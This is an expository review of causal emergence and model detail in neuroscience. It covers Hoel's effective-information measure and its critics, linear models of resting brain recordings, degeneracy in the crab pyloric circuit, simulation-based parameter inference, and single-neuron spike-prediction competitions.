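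| Starting probabilities for states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information in the detailed state | Information in the merged state |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's defence of the comparison draws on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a noisy channel's capacity is the most information it can carry with the best choice of inputs. The four-state system is like a channel that scrambles three of its four symbols. If a sender uses all four equally often, it wastes effort on differences that the receiver can't detect. If it treats the three as one symbol and uses that symbol half the time, it reaches the channel's capacity of 1 bit. On this view, a coarse description is a code that makes good use of what the system's causes can do. This is true of the example, but the detailed system has the same capacity and reaches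 it with the same inputs.

### The objections

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, a half-satirical 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that causal emergence is only a matter of normalisation. If all microstates start out equally likely, macrostates that contain more microstates start out more likely than others. If the coarse probabilities had to follow from the detailed ones in this way, the detailed state would always predict at least as well as the coarse one. Hoel replies that this requirement would make ordinary experiments nonsensical, since nobody measuring how a light switch affects a bulb weights "on" and "off" by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to each.

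Hoel is right that an experimenter may test the two positions of a switch equally often, but the size of the emergence then depends on how finely the modeller has divided each position into detailed states. If we split state 4 into three states that also shuffle at random among themselves, the detailed description has six states in two groups of three, and its effective information rises to exactly 1 bit. The causal emergence disappears, although the merged system behaves just as before.

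*Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) argues that coarse-graining adds no causal power, because every intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on some microstate. For example, one can't change the temperature of a room without changing the motion of its molecules. Dewhurst concludes that the emergence the measure could establish is epistemic, meaning that it concerns which description tells us more, given what we want to know. He still thinks the measure is valuable, because it could identify what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, regularities that a coarse description captures more efficiently than a list of every detail.

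Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that effective information can favour merging states that behave quite differently. In one of their examples, a system in state 1 moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. From state 2 the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the system never leaves state 3. State 1 is therefore twice as likely as state 2 to lead to state 3. Yet merging states 1 and 2 raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the merged description is better by Hoel's criterion.

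Putting the system into such a macrostate has an ambiguous effect, because the effect depends on which microstate the experimenter happens to produce. Eberhardt and Lee compare such a macrostate to total cholesterol. If one type of cholesterol harms the heart and another protects it, a treatment that raises the total could do either. Hoel's calculation removes the ambiguity by averaging the effects of the microstates with equal weights, but Eberhardt and Lee see no reason why an actual treatment would follow those weights.

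They also show that the best description can depend on how often someone observes the system. In their three-state example, maximising effective information merges two of the states if the modeller considers one time step, but none if the modeller considers two steps at once. This would be awkward for neuroscience, since the number of brain states in a model could change with the scanner's sampling rate.

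Effective information can also fall after a merger with closure. Merging states A and B in the original memory circuit of the previous section lowers it from 0.625 to 0.610 bits. The detailed version scores higher because it also predicts, to some degree, whether the circuit will be in A or B next, which the modeller may not care about. Effective information is therefore a poor guide to which details a model can omit, since it can rise after a merger without closure and fall after one with closure.

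### Spreading causes over several scales

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory. The first version depended on the uniform starting probabilities, and it named a single best scale, although brains and computers seem to work at several. The new version begins with two properties of causes. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect likely, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not have happened without it. (These are properties of causes within a system, not of levels in a model.)

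The two properties, averaged over a whole system and expressed in terms of information, become determinism (how predictable the next state is) and specificity (the degree to which different states lead to different next states). Each runs from 0 to 1. Hoel adds them and subtracts 1, and the result equals effective information divided by its maximum, log<sub>2</sub> n. He then follows a path of successive mergers from the finest description to the coarsest useful one, and credits each merger with the resulting increase in this number.

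In the four-state example, the detailed description scores 0.81/2, or 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and adding state 3 to them raises it to 1, so the two mergers contribute 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel's measure of emergent complexity is the entropy of these contributions, which is high when they are spread over many scales and zero when they all come from one. Here it is 0.87 bits, out of a maximum of 1 for two steps. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), the published version of the theory, compares two similar eight-state systems. The one with little structure between its finest and coarsest scales has an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits, while the one with groups within groups has 2.56 bits.

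The revision answers some of the objections. Hoel allows only mergers that are consistent with the detailed dynamics, which should exclude cases like Eberhardt and Lee's first example. In the memory circuit, the merger also raises the new score from 0.39 to 0.61. The gains don't require uniform starting probabilities. *Consilience in Causation* examined a range of measures of causal strength under different intervention distributions, and each was higher for a coarse description in at least some cases.

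Aaronson's point still holds, though. In a system with eight states in two groups of four, which moves at random within its group and never leaves it, knowing the state gives 1 bit about the future whether the description has eight states or two. The score rises from 1/3 to 1 only because the description is shorter, since specifying one of eight states takes 3 bits and specifying one of two takes 1. Hoel denies that this is mere compression and separates causation from prediction. The exact positions of the molecules in a room would predict a thermostat's reading, but they weren't necessary for it, since many other arrangements would have produced the same 20°C. That is a good reason to name the temperature as the cause, and it is close to Woodward's idea that some details make no further difference once the higher-level variable is given. But it doesn't mean that a model with the temperature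 alone would predict better than one with the molecules.

The theory is also hard to apply to real systems. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and ten states in 115,975, so nobody can check every grouping of a brain's states. Different paths through the groupings may also divide the credit differently, and Hoel leaves combining them to future work.

### Comparing a whole with its parts

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) ask whether a feature of the whole carries information about the future that no single part carries, rather than whether a coarse description is better than the complete detailed one. Their theory divides the information in the parts into information that several parts duplicate, information that only one part carries, and synergy, which is available only from several parts together.

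Two neurons are each either active or silent, and a feature records whether exactly one of them is active. At each step, the neurons take on a random pattern from those that leave the feature unchanged. If exactly one neuron was active, exactly one will be active next, though it may be the other one. The feature's current value therefore predicts its next value perfectly, which is 1 bit of information. Neither neuron alone gives any information about the feature's next value. Rosas and colleagues subtract the information each neuron gives from the information the feature gives, which here leaves 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. A positive result is enough to count the feature as emergent.

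This is consistent with information theory, because the states of both neurons together also give the full bit. The test is practical for large systems because it needs only the feature and one part at a time, not every combination of parts. However, it subtracts the same information repeatedly when parts duplicate one another. If 100 neurons each carried the same bit as the feature, the result would be 1 − 100 = −99, and a negative result is inconclusive.

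The theory distinguishes two forms of emergence. In downward causation, a feature of the whole helps predict what individual parts will do. In causal decoupling, the feature predicts the future of the whole without predicting any single part, as in the two-neuron example. In a conference paper on the same work, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2020) report tests on the Game of Life and on electrical recordings from the surface of the cortex in macaques reaching for objects. The recordings suggested that the brain's representation of the movement may be causally decoupled from the activity of single recording sites.

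Hoel objects that these measures depend on how varied the observed data are. In a ring where each component copies its neighbour, every component fully determines the next, but the mutual information between present and future is zero if they all start in the same state every time. This matters for recordings, where the experimenter observes whatever the brain happens to do. Liu and Zhang note that effective information, synergy and other indicators of emergence are different quantities and can rank the same system differently.

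### Causal emergence in the mouse cortex

In *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice*, Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025) applied effective information to recordings of calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire, from across the upper surface of the cortex in five mice. Each mouse was awake for 100 seconds, breathed an anaesthetic for ten minutes and then recovered. The team grouped the neurons into 32 clusters and trained neural networks to predict the next moment's activity from 32 variables, then from 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

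The single variable had the highest effective information at every stage, and its advantage over the 32 clusters was greatest when the mice were awake and smallest under anaesthesia. Emergent complexity, calculated using Hoel's method, was also higher in awake mice than under anaesthesia, which means intermediate scales contributed more. Shuffling the recordings in time lowered the effective information. Doubling the number of clusters changed neither the best scale nor the order of the three stages.

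Wang and colleagues call the single variable a "conscious variable", which goes beyond the evidence. Their training procedure searched for coarse variables with high effective information, so finding some is unsurprising. They intervened only inside the trained networks and did not push the mouse's cortex into each state to see what followed. Their most detailed description was already an average over many cells, so the comparison does not cover single neurons. The study does support the claim that the measure separates waking from anaesthesia, but simpler statistics of brain activity do that too.

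### When limited data favour the simpler model

The statistical claim needs no special theory of causes. Averaged over the many data sets that a modeller might have collected, the squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains on average because the model's form is wrong. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the modeller had collected a different sample. Noise is the variation that no model can predict. Adding correct detail to a model reduces its bias but usually increases its variance, because the modeller must estimate more parameters from the same data.

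For example, a researcher might want to predict how strongly each of ten neurons will respond to a touch. The neurons' true average responses have a variance of 4 (spikes/s)² around the group's average, and each neuron's response varies from trial to trial with a variance of 36 (spikes/s)². A detailed model estimates a separate average for each neuron, and a coarse model uses one average for all ten. With four trials per neuron, the detailed model has no bias and a variance of 36/4, or 9. The coarse model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 36/40, or 0.9.

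| Trials per cell | Error of the detailed model | Error of the coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 9.0 = 9.0 | 4 + 0.9 = 4.9 |
| 8 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 | 4 + 0.45 = 4.45 |
| 25 | 0 + 1.44 = 1.44 | 4 + 0.14 = 4.14 |

Noise adds an error of 36 to both models. With fewer than about eight trials, the coarse model has the lower error, even though it treats the ten cells as alike and they are not. With more trials, the detailed model has the lower error, and the coarse model's error, excluding noise, never falls below 4.

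A modeller can combine the two models. With four trials per cell, a prediction that gives one-third weight to the cell's own average and two-thirds to the group's has an error of 3.6, lower than either model alone. The cell averages are therefore useful even when there are too few trials to rely only on them.

The coarse model's advantage here depends on the sample, not on the neurons. Someone who knew each cell's true average would always do better with the detailed model, so this argument does not support causal emergence.

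### Linear models of the resting brain

Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023), in *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, tested whether extra complexity improves models of recordings from whole brain regions. A linear model predicts the next value of each signal as a weighted sum of present and past values. Single neurons are nonlinear, since doubling an input below a cell's threshold may produce no spikes or many. Many modellers had assumed that an accurate model of brain regions must be nonlinear too.

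The team used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, from 700 people at rest, and recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 others, also at rest. For each person, the team fitted several families of models to part of the data and predicted the rest one time step ahead. The linear models included autoregressive ones, which use only past values of the recorded signals. The nonlinear models included deep neural networks and neural mass models, in which a few averaged variables represent the activity of a whole population of neurons. The team compared how accurate the predictions were, how long they took to compute, and how closely the remaining errors resembled pure noise.

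Linear autoregressive models performed best on all three measures for both kinds of recording, and took at most about a tenth as long as the fastest nonlinear models. One nonlinear method matched them on the MRI data. But it fits a linear model to a neighbourhood of similar past states, and the best neighbourhood was so large that the method was almost linear overall. Adding a biological detail, the delayed response of blood flow to neural activity, made the linear model less accurate. Nozari and colleagues suggest that the extra flexibility led the model to fit chance features of the sample.

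One neural network explained over 97% of the variance in the electrode recordings, but simply predicting that each sample will equal the one before it does just as well, because the signal barely changes between samples. On the MRI data, the same kind of network did worse than this simple baseline. The linear models were also incomplete, since their errors on both kinds of recording still contained structure that pure noise would lack.

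Nozari and colleagues used simulations to find out why the nonlinearity disappears. The first reason is averaging over space. Imagine many cells that each jump from silent to active when their input rises above zero. If the cells' inputs vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, half of the cells are active on average. Raising every input by 0.1 activates 54% of them, and raising it by 0.2 activates 58%. Doubling the increase roughly doubles the effect, so the population responds almost linearly although no cell does. If all the cells received identical inputs, they would all become active at once, and averaging would change nothing. In the simulations, averaging removed the nonlinearity as long as the correlation between units fell with distance. A simple curved response became linear after averaging about five units, while realistic spiking neurons needed between 100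 and 10,000.

Averaging over time has a similar effect, and blood flow smooths neural activity over seconds. Measurement noise also blurs curved relationships, and in the simulations it hid them completely once it was as strong as the signal. The last reason is a shortage of data. With about 1,000 time points, the team's best nonlinear method could not beat a linear one once a system had 40 or more dimensions, even when the true relationship was nonlinear and free of noise. A grid with just two points along each of 40 dimensions would need 2<sup>40</sup> points, or about a trillion.

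Averaging over space and time changes the quantity being modelled, so a linear model of a regional average could remain adequate with any amount of data. But noise and small samples only hide the nonlinearity, and better scanners or longer recordings could reveal it. Part of the comparison suggests that more data alone wouldn't be enough. When the team predicted one MRI region from another, or one electrode from its own past, they could estimate the best predictor of any form, and it did no better than a linear one. They couldn't do this for the whole brain at once, and they say an untested nonlinear method might still do better.

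The result also applies only to the brain at rest. A linear system can't have several separate stable states, so a linear model could not reproduce how a decision circuit commits to one of two options. Large disturbances can also push a population far outside the range in which its response is nearly linear. In the example above, raising every input by 2 activates 98% of the cells, so raising it by 4 can activate at most the remaining 2%. Nozari and colleagues cite an earlier study of people with epilepsy whose scalp recordings looked mostly linear between seizures and in the middle of them, but mostly nonlinear as seizures began and ended.

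## What follows when different parts produce the same behaviour?

A modeller who includes ion channels and synapses has to choose values for them, and recordings of a circuit's activity may not be enough to determine those values, because very different settings can produce the same activity. Biologists use the term degeneracy when structurally different parts, or different parameter settings, serve the same function. One of the best-studied cases is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers can identify its cells individually, and the ganglion keeps working for hours in a dish.

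### A rhythm with three phases

The ganglion generates two rhythms, the slower gastric mill rhythm and the faster pyloric rhythm. The pyloric rhythm drives the muscles that filter food, and in lobsters it repeats about every 1.5 seconds. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in crabs it comes from 13 neurons. Three types of cell fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order: the pyloric dilator (PD) cells, then the lateral pyloric (LP) cell, then the pyloric (PY) cells.

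The rhythm starts in a pacemaker of one anterior burster (AB) cell and two PD cells, which burst together because they are electrically connected. As *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* explains, the LP and PY cells fire out of phase with the pacemaker because it rhythmically inhibits them. When the inhibition wears off, they rebound and fire their own bursts.

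The pacemaker's AB cell releases glutamate, which acts quickly, and its PD cells release acetylcholine, which acts slowly. The LP cell rebounds first because it receives mostly fast inhibition, while the PY cells receive mostly slow inhibition and take longer to recover.

### Twenty million simulated circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely an animal has to set its channels and synapses to produce this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons (a pacemaker, an LP cell and a PY cell) connected by seven synapses. Each neuron had eight types of ion channel, and the conductance of each type, which measures how easily current flows through it, could differ between versions of the neuron.

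The team chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP cell and six of the PY cell, which gave 150 combinations of neurons. Each version behaved like a real cell cut off from the rest of the circuit. Each synapse could have one of five strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. The three synapses onto the PY cell had a sixth option, so there were 5<sup>4</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup>, or 135,000, combinations of synapses. The team simulated all 20,250,000 circuits (150 × 135,000), which took several months.

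About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the team measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as cycle length, the duration of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A simulated circuit passed if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The circuits that passed had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a realistic rhythm with suitable synapses. Among these circuits, six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, including zero. Prinz and colleagues then looked for circuits that matched a chosen example to within 10% on all 15 features. They found 534 matches for a fast rhythm, 633 for a medium one and 207 for a slow one. Within each group, most synapses still spanned the full range of strengths.

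The rhythm did constrain a few features of the circuit, which are called stiff directions in the language of sloppy models. The synapse from the LP cell to the PY cell was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. Fast, medium and slow circuits used different pacemakers, so cycle length gives some information about the pacemaker.

Almost any value of a single synapse can work, but most combinations of values don't. Nearly 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. The count of 452,516 that passed may also be too high. A real ganglion has to respond properly to neuromodulators as well as produce its normal rhythm, and Prinz and colleagues note that adding this requirement could rule out some of the circuits.

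### Differences between real animals

Conductances also differ widely between real crabs. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems of Crabs*, reports a two- to six-fold range in each measured conductance and level of channel gene expression in identified neurons. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the same neuron from 22 crabs. The largest values were 2.9, 3.1 and 4.0 times the smallest, and the standard deviations were about a third of the averages. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues found less variation in the normal rhythms of 346 crabs, where features such as burst timing typically varied by about a tenth of their average.

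There is evidence that measurement error does not explain the wide spread. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* compares the amount of messenger RNA for one channel, the H channel, in each crab's two PD cells. Cells use messenger RNA to build channels, so the amount is an indirect measure of how many channels they have. The amounts differed three- to four-fold between crabs, but the two cells of a single crab matched closely. Large random errors would have made those two cells differ as well.

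The values are also correlated. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, found that levels of channel messenger RNA varied three- to nine-fold in neurons that drive the crab's heart, and that the levels for many pairs of channels rose and fell together. Earlier measurements in the stomatogastric ganglion had shown the same pattern.

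### Why the average neuron can fail

Modellers often set a parameter to the average of measurements from several animals. Golowasch and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by building 2,000 model neurons with random conductances. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike in each burst. The team treated them as recordings of the same cell from 164 animals and built a model neuron from their average conductances, but this neuron fired three spikes per burst.

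| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

The average fails because a second spike needs both enough sodium current to start it and enough potassium current to bring the voltage back down after the first spike. A neuron that is short of either current fires a single spike, so on a graph with sodium on one axis and potassium on the other, the one-spike neurons form an L along the axes. The average of points on both arms of the L lies between the arms, where neurons have enough of both currents to fire repeatedly.

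Adjusting the average model slightly would not reliably fix it. When Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired one spike per burst. Measuring each conductance separately would not have revealed the problem either. Low values were common for each one, and the L shape appeared only when the team plotted both conductances from the same cell. Averaging did work for the neurons that fired two or more spikes, because those did not lie in such an awkwardly shaped region.

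### What heat reveals

A crab's body is as warm as the water around it, so its neurons have to work at many temperatures. Heat makes ion channels open and close faster, some more than others. The temperature coefficient, or Q<sub>10</sub>, is the factor by which a process speeds up or grows when the temperature rises by 10°C. If one channel has a Q<sub>10</sub> of 1.5 and another has a Q<sub>10</sub> of 3, a rise of 15°C makes the first 1.8 times as fast and the second 5.2 times as fast. Channels whose timing was well matched in cold water could easily become mismatched in warm water.

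In the crab *Cancer borealis*, the pyloric rhythm speeds up as the temperature rises from 7°C to 23°C, but the cells keep firing in the same order and at about the same points in the cycle. Marder reports that this holds in virtually every animal, even though their conductances differ.

The animals differed at higher temperatures, where each crab's rhythm broke down, or "crashed", in its own way. Stein, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, saw similar variety in two other species. In some animals the neurons burst irregularly, while in others some cells fired continuously and others stopped altogether. A crab's history matters too. Marder describes crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 whose rhythms had stopped completely by 31°C, while crabs caught in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, still had robust rhythms at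 that temperature. At 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature, all of them looked normal.

These experiments recorded spikes, not conductances, so they can't prove that differences in conductance caused the different crashes, but simulations support that explanation. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) built 36 models of the pyloric circuit that worked from 10°C to 25°C. Each model needed values for 31 conductances and 24 temperature coefficients. Random guesses almost never work, so they used a search algorithm that repeatedly varies the best candidates, first to find conductances that gave a normal rhythm at 10°C, and then to find temperature coefficients that preserved the rhythm up to 25°C. Several sets of coefficients worked for each of the 36 sets of conductances.

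The models kept their rhythm by relying on different currents at different temperatures. In one of them, the A-type potassium current caused much of the voltage drop after the last spike of a burst at 10°C. As the temperature rose, its share shrank and that of a calcium-activated potassium current grew until it dominated at 25°C. Because this shift was gradual, it was not visible in the rhythm.

Blocking one of these currents can have different effects at different temperatures. When Alonso and Marder removed the calcium-activated current from one model, the rhythm slowed at 10°C but the circuit fell silent at 25°C. In another model, removing the A-type current badly disrupted the rhythm at 10°C but left it nearly normal at 25°C. For most currents, about half of the models responded differently at the two temperatures. Above 25°C the models' rhythms broke down through different mechanisms,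 as appeared to happen in real crabs.

The behaviour of some models also depended on their past. One PD cell fell silent as the temperature rose and did not start firing again until the temperature was about 2°C below the point where it had stopped. Within that range, knowing the temperature and every conductance would not be enough to predict whether the cell was firing. One would also need to know whether the circuit was warming or cooling, or what it was doing a moment earlier.

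Changes in conditions don't always reveal the differences between parts that produce the same behaviour. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, which simulates neurons in baths with different potassium concentrations, describes some parameter sets that diverge in new conditions and others that still behave alike.

### Finding every setting that fits

If so many circuits can produce a normal rhythm, a modeller needs a way to find out what a recording can determine about the circuit. A parameter is identifiable if the available data can single out its value. Fitting one model to the data can't show whether a parameter is identifiable, because the search stops at one answer without checking whether others fit equally well.

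Bayesian inference can describe the whole range of parameter values that fit the data. It starts with a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before looking at the data. It then gives more weight to values that would have been likely to produce the data, and the result is called the posterior. For a detailed circuit, computing that likelihood is usually impractical, because countless different voltage traces share the same cycle length and burst times.

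Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, get round this with simulation-based inference. They draw many random sets of parameters from the prior, simulate the circuit with each one and record features of the output. They then train an artificial neural network to take these features and return a probability for every possible set of parameters, adjusting it to give as much probability as possible to the set that produced each output. Finally, they give the trained network the features of a real recording.

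A small example shows why this recovers every answer. Suppose the synapse from the earlier example of sloppy parameters has a strength of 1, 2 or 4 and a time constant of 25, 50 or 100 milliseconds, and we can measure only its average drive, the product of the two. If we simulate all nine combinations equally often, three give a drive of 100 (1 × 100, 2 × 50 and 4 × 25). A network that put all its probability on one of these three would do badly whenever another was correct, so it does best by giving each a probability of one third.

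In this example, the strength and the time constant both matter, even though every value listed for each is possible. If we picked the two independently from those lists, we would get a drive of 100 only a third of the time.

Gonçalves and colleagues used the method to infer 31 conductances from 18 features of the pyloric rhythm recorded in one crab. All three neurons burst in only 174,000 of their 18.5 million simulations, and they trained the network on those. Testing every combination of five values for each conductance would have taken 5<sup>31</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, simulations.

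As in the small example, many conductances could take almost any value in the allowed range, yet circuits with independently drawn conductances rarely produced the rhythm. With 29 conductances fixed at working values, the remaining two had to lie in a narrow band, and often one could compensate for the other. For instance, a larger A-type potassium current was paired with a larger H current in all three neurons. Experimenters had already found that making PD and LP cells produce extra A-type channels also increased their H current.

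The team also picked two working circuits with very different conductances and found a continuous path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. Small steps off the path in the worst direction quickly destroyed the rhythm. An animal's conductances could therefore, in principle, drift far from their original values without destroying the rhythm, provided that they changed together.

Gonçalves and colleagues say that the method becomes difficult with more than about 30 parameters, and that they can't rule out further solutions in isolated regions that the simulations missed. The answer also depends on which features the modeller chooses. When Gonçalves and colleagues used only the number of spikes to infer the settings of a single-neuron model with eight parameters, the model produced the right number of spikes at the wrong times. Adding six features of the voltage narrowed the range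 of possible settings and brought the simulated voltage closer to the data. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* presents a more recent method, designed for speed, that generates whole groups of matching neuron models from their spike times.

### What to measure for which prediction

A recording of a crab's pyloric rhythm is enough to predict what the rhythm will do over the next few minutes at 11°C. Its cycle length and burst times are steady, and Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues found that every feature they measured varied less within one animal than between animals. An animal's own recent rhythm is therefore a better guide than the species average. A modeller who needs a working circuit, perhaps to drive a simulated stomach, can use any of the hundreds of thousands of model circuits that passed Prinz and colleagues' test.

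A modeller can't predict how a particular crab's rhythm will fail in hot water from its normal rhythm alone. The crab's conductances could supply the missing information, and the modeller may not need all of them. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) simulated 7,690 circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other. The neurons in every circuit alternated almost perfectly, but the circuits responded differently when the researchers strengthened or weakened a channel. Certain combinations of a few conductances predicted the response even when the rest were unknown.

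Some conductances are also more important to measure than others. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) randomly changed the conductances of 100 simulated pyloric circuits. Each circuit had its own weak points, but all 100 tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the channels within their neurons. For this circuit, errors in channel conductances would probably spoil a model sooner than errors in synaptic conductances.

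Experimenters can rarely measure dozens of conductances in one animal, but they can gently disturb its circuit and record the response. Onasch and Gjorgjieva argue that such responses can reveal differences in conductance that are not apparent in normal activity. A modeller may therefore learn more from a few minutes of recording at several temperatures than from hours at one.

A population's average crash temperature is easier to predict because it seems to follow the temperature of the sea where the crabs lived, so water records may be useful even without any data on channels. To predict how crashes vary, a modeller can simulate heating many different working circuits instead of one average circuit. These circuits have to resemble those in the real population, however. Conductances are correlated in real crabs, so sampling all working circuits equally could include many that no crab has.

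## How much detail does a model of a neuron need?

Prinz and colleagues gave each of their model crab neurons eight types of ion channel but only one voltage for the whole cell. A pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, receives its input through thousands of synapses spread over branching fibres called dendrites, and the voltage can differ from branch to branch. A model of such a cell may need one equation or several hundred, depending on where the input arrives and what the model has to predict.

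### From one equation to several hundred

A point neuron has no spatial extent. The simplest one in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single equation:

τ dV/dt = −V + RI

Here V is the voltage above its resting value, I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance and τ is the time constant with which the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets V to zero. In the circuit model of *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions*, τ is 30 milliseconds, the threshold is 10 millivolts and a cell cannot fire again for 2 milliseconds after a spike. A steady current that would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts takes it to the threshold in 30 × ln 2, or about 21 milliseconds. With the 2-millisecond pause added, the cell fires about 44 times a second. A current that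 would raise the voltage by only 9 millivolts never makes it fire.

Most real pyramidal cells fire more and more slowly under steady input, which is called adaptation. A modeller can imitate this by raising the threshold after every spike and letting it sink back. If each spike adds 4 millivolts to the threshold, and this increase fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, the same steady current now produces a first spike after 21 milliseconds and then gaps of 33 and 47 milliseconds, if we ignore the 2-millisecond pause.

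An integrate-and-fire model contains no mechanism for the spike itself, because the modeller simply declares that one has happened. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, working with the giant nerve fibre of the squid, explained how ion channels produce it:

C dV/dt = I − g<sub>Na</sub>m³h(V − E<sub>Na</sub>) − g<sub>K</sub>n⁴(V − E<sub>K</sub>) − g<sub>L</sub>(V − E<sub>L</sub>)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the largest conductance that type of channel can have, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, from 0 to 1. Each has its own equation, such as dm/dt = (m<sub>∞</sub>(V) − m)/τ<sub>m</sub>(V), in which both the target value m<sub>∞</sub> and how fast m approaches it depend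 on the voltage.

A small rise in voltage opens the m gates, sodium enters, and the voltage rises further. Because the equation cubes m, raising m from 0.05 to 0.9 multiplies the sodium conductance by nearly 6,000. The slower h gates then close the sodium channels while the n gates open the potassium channels, and the voltage falls again.

A compartment model divides the cell into pieces, each with its own voltage and channels. The current between two neighbouring pieces is proportional to the difference in their voltages. A cell with 100 compartments and the squid's channels in each would have 400 variables.

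Adding equations to a neuron model increases the range of things it can predict. *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?* (Brette, 2015) distinguishes this range from the accuracy of the predictions. A Hodgkin-Huxley model can predict the effect of a drug that blocks potassium channels and an integrate-and-fire model can't, but the Hodgkin-Huxley model won't necessarily predict ordinary spikes better.

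### The spike-prediction competitions

Between 2007 and 2009, a series of competitions tested how well models predict ordinary spikes. *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) describes the first two rounds. In the main challenge, experimenters injected the same fluctuating current several times into the cell body of a rat pyramidal cell kept alive in a slice of cortex. Contestants received part of the recording to fit their models. For the rest, they received only the input current and had to predict when the cell fired.

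The score is based on how many of the model's spikes fall within a few milliseconds of a real one. Suppose the neuron and the model each fire 220 spikes in 22 seconds, and 160 of them coincide to within 4 milliseconds. Random spikes at the same rate would coincide about 18 times, and correcting for this gives a score of 0.70 out of 1. The neuron's own response to the same input also varies, so the organisers divide the model's score by the score between two of the neuron's responses. If that is 0.88, the model gets 0.70/0.88, or 80%. This is roughly the share of the predictable spikes that the model predicted.

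| Year | Input to the cell body | Best adaptive model | Plain leaky integrate-and-fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Fluctuating current | 82% | not listed |
| 2008 | Fluctuating excitatory and inhibitory conductances | 91% | 48% |
| 2009 | Current imitating six groups of input cells | 72% or 76% | at most 38% |

The best score for 2007 belongs to a model that the organisers ran themselves. *Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012) gives the 2009 winner's score as 76.2% in one passage and 71.6% in another. The winner was a point neuron whose threshold jumped after each spike and recovered over 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds. Its only free parameters were the sizes of the three jumps, and every rival had more. Adaptation made the difference, and models that included it beat those that didn't in every round. Having few parameters wasn't enough, since the plain integrate-and-fire neuron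 did about half as well as the winner.

The same approach also worked in a living brain. In another part of the 2009 competition, contestants used the spikes of a retinal cell to predict those of the cell it drives in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Gerstner and Naud (2009), in *How good are neuron models*, report that a threshold model predicted 90.5% of the geniculate cell's spike activity, 11% better than the original analysis of the data.

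Hardly anyone entered a detailed model in the competitions, so the results don't show that detailed models are worse. One late entry, a compartment model fitted with the best optimisation methods of the time, would have come third. Contestants had 38 seconds of recording in 2009, and a biophysical model could have close to a hundred parameters, so the difficulty of fitting may explain both the shortage of detailed entries and the third-place result. The scoring also slightly favours models that produce the same output every time over models that reproduce the neuron's variability.

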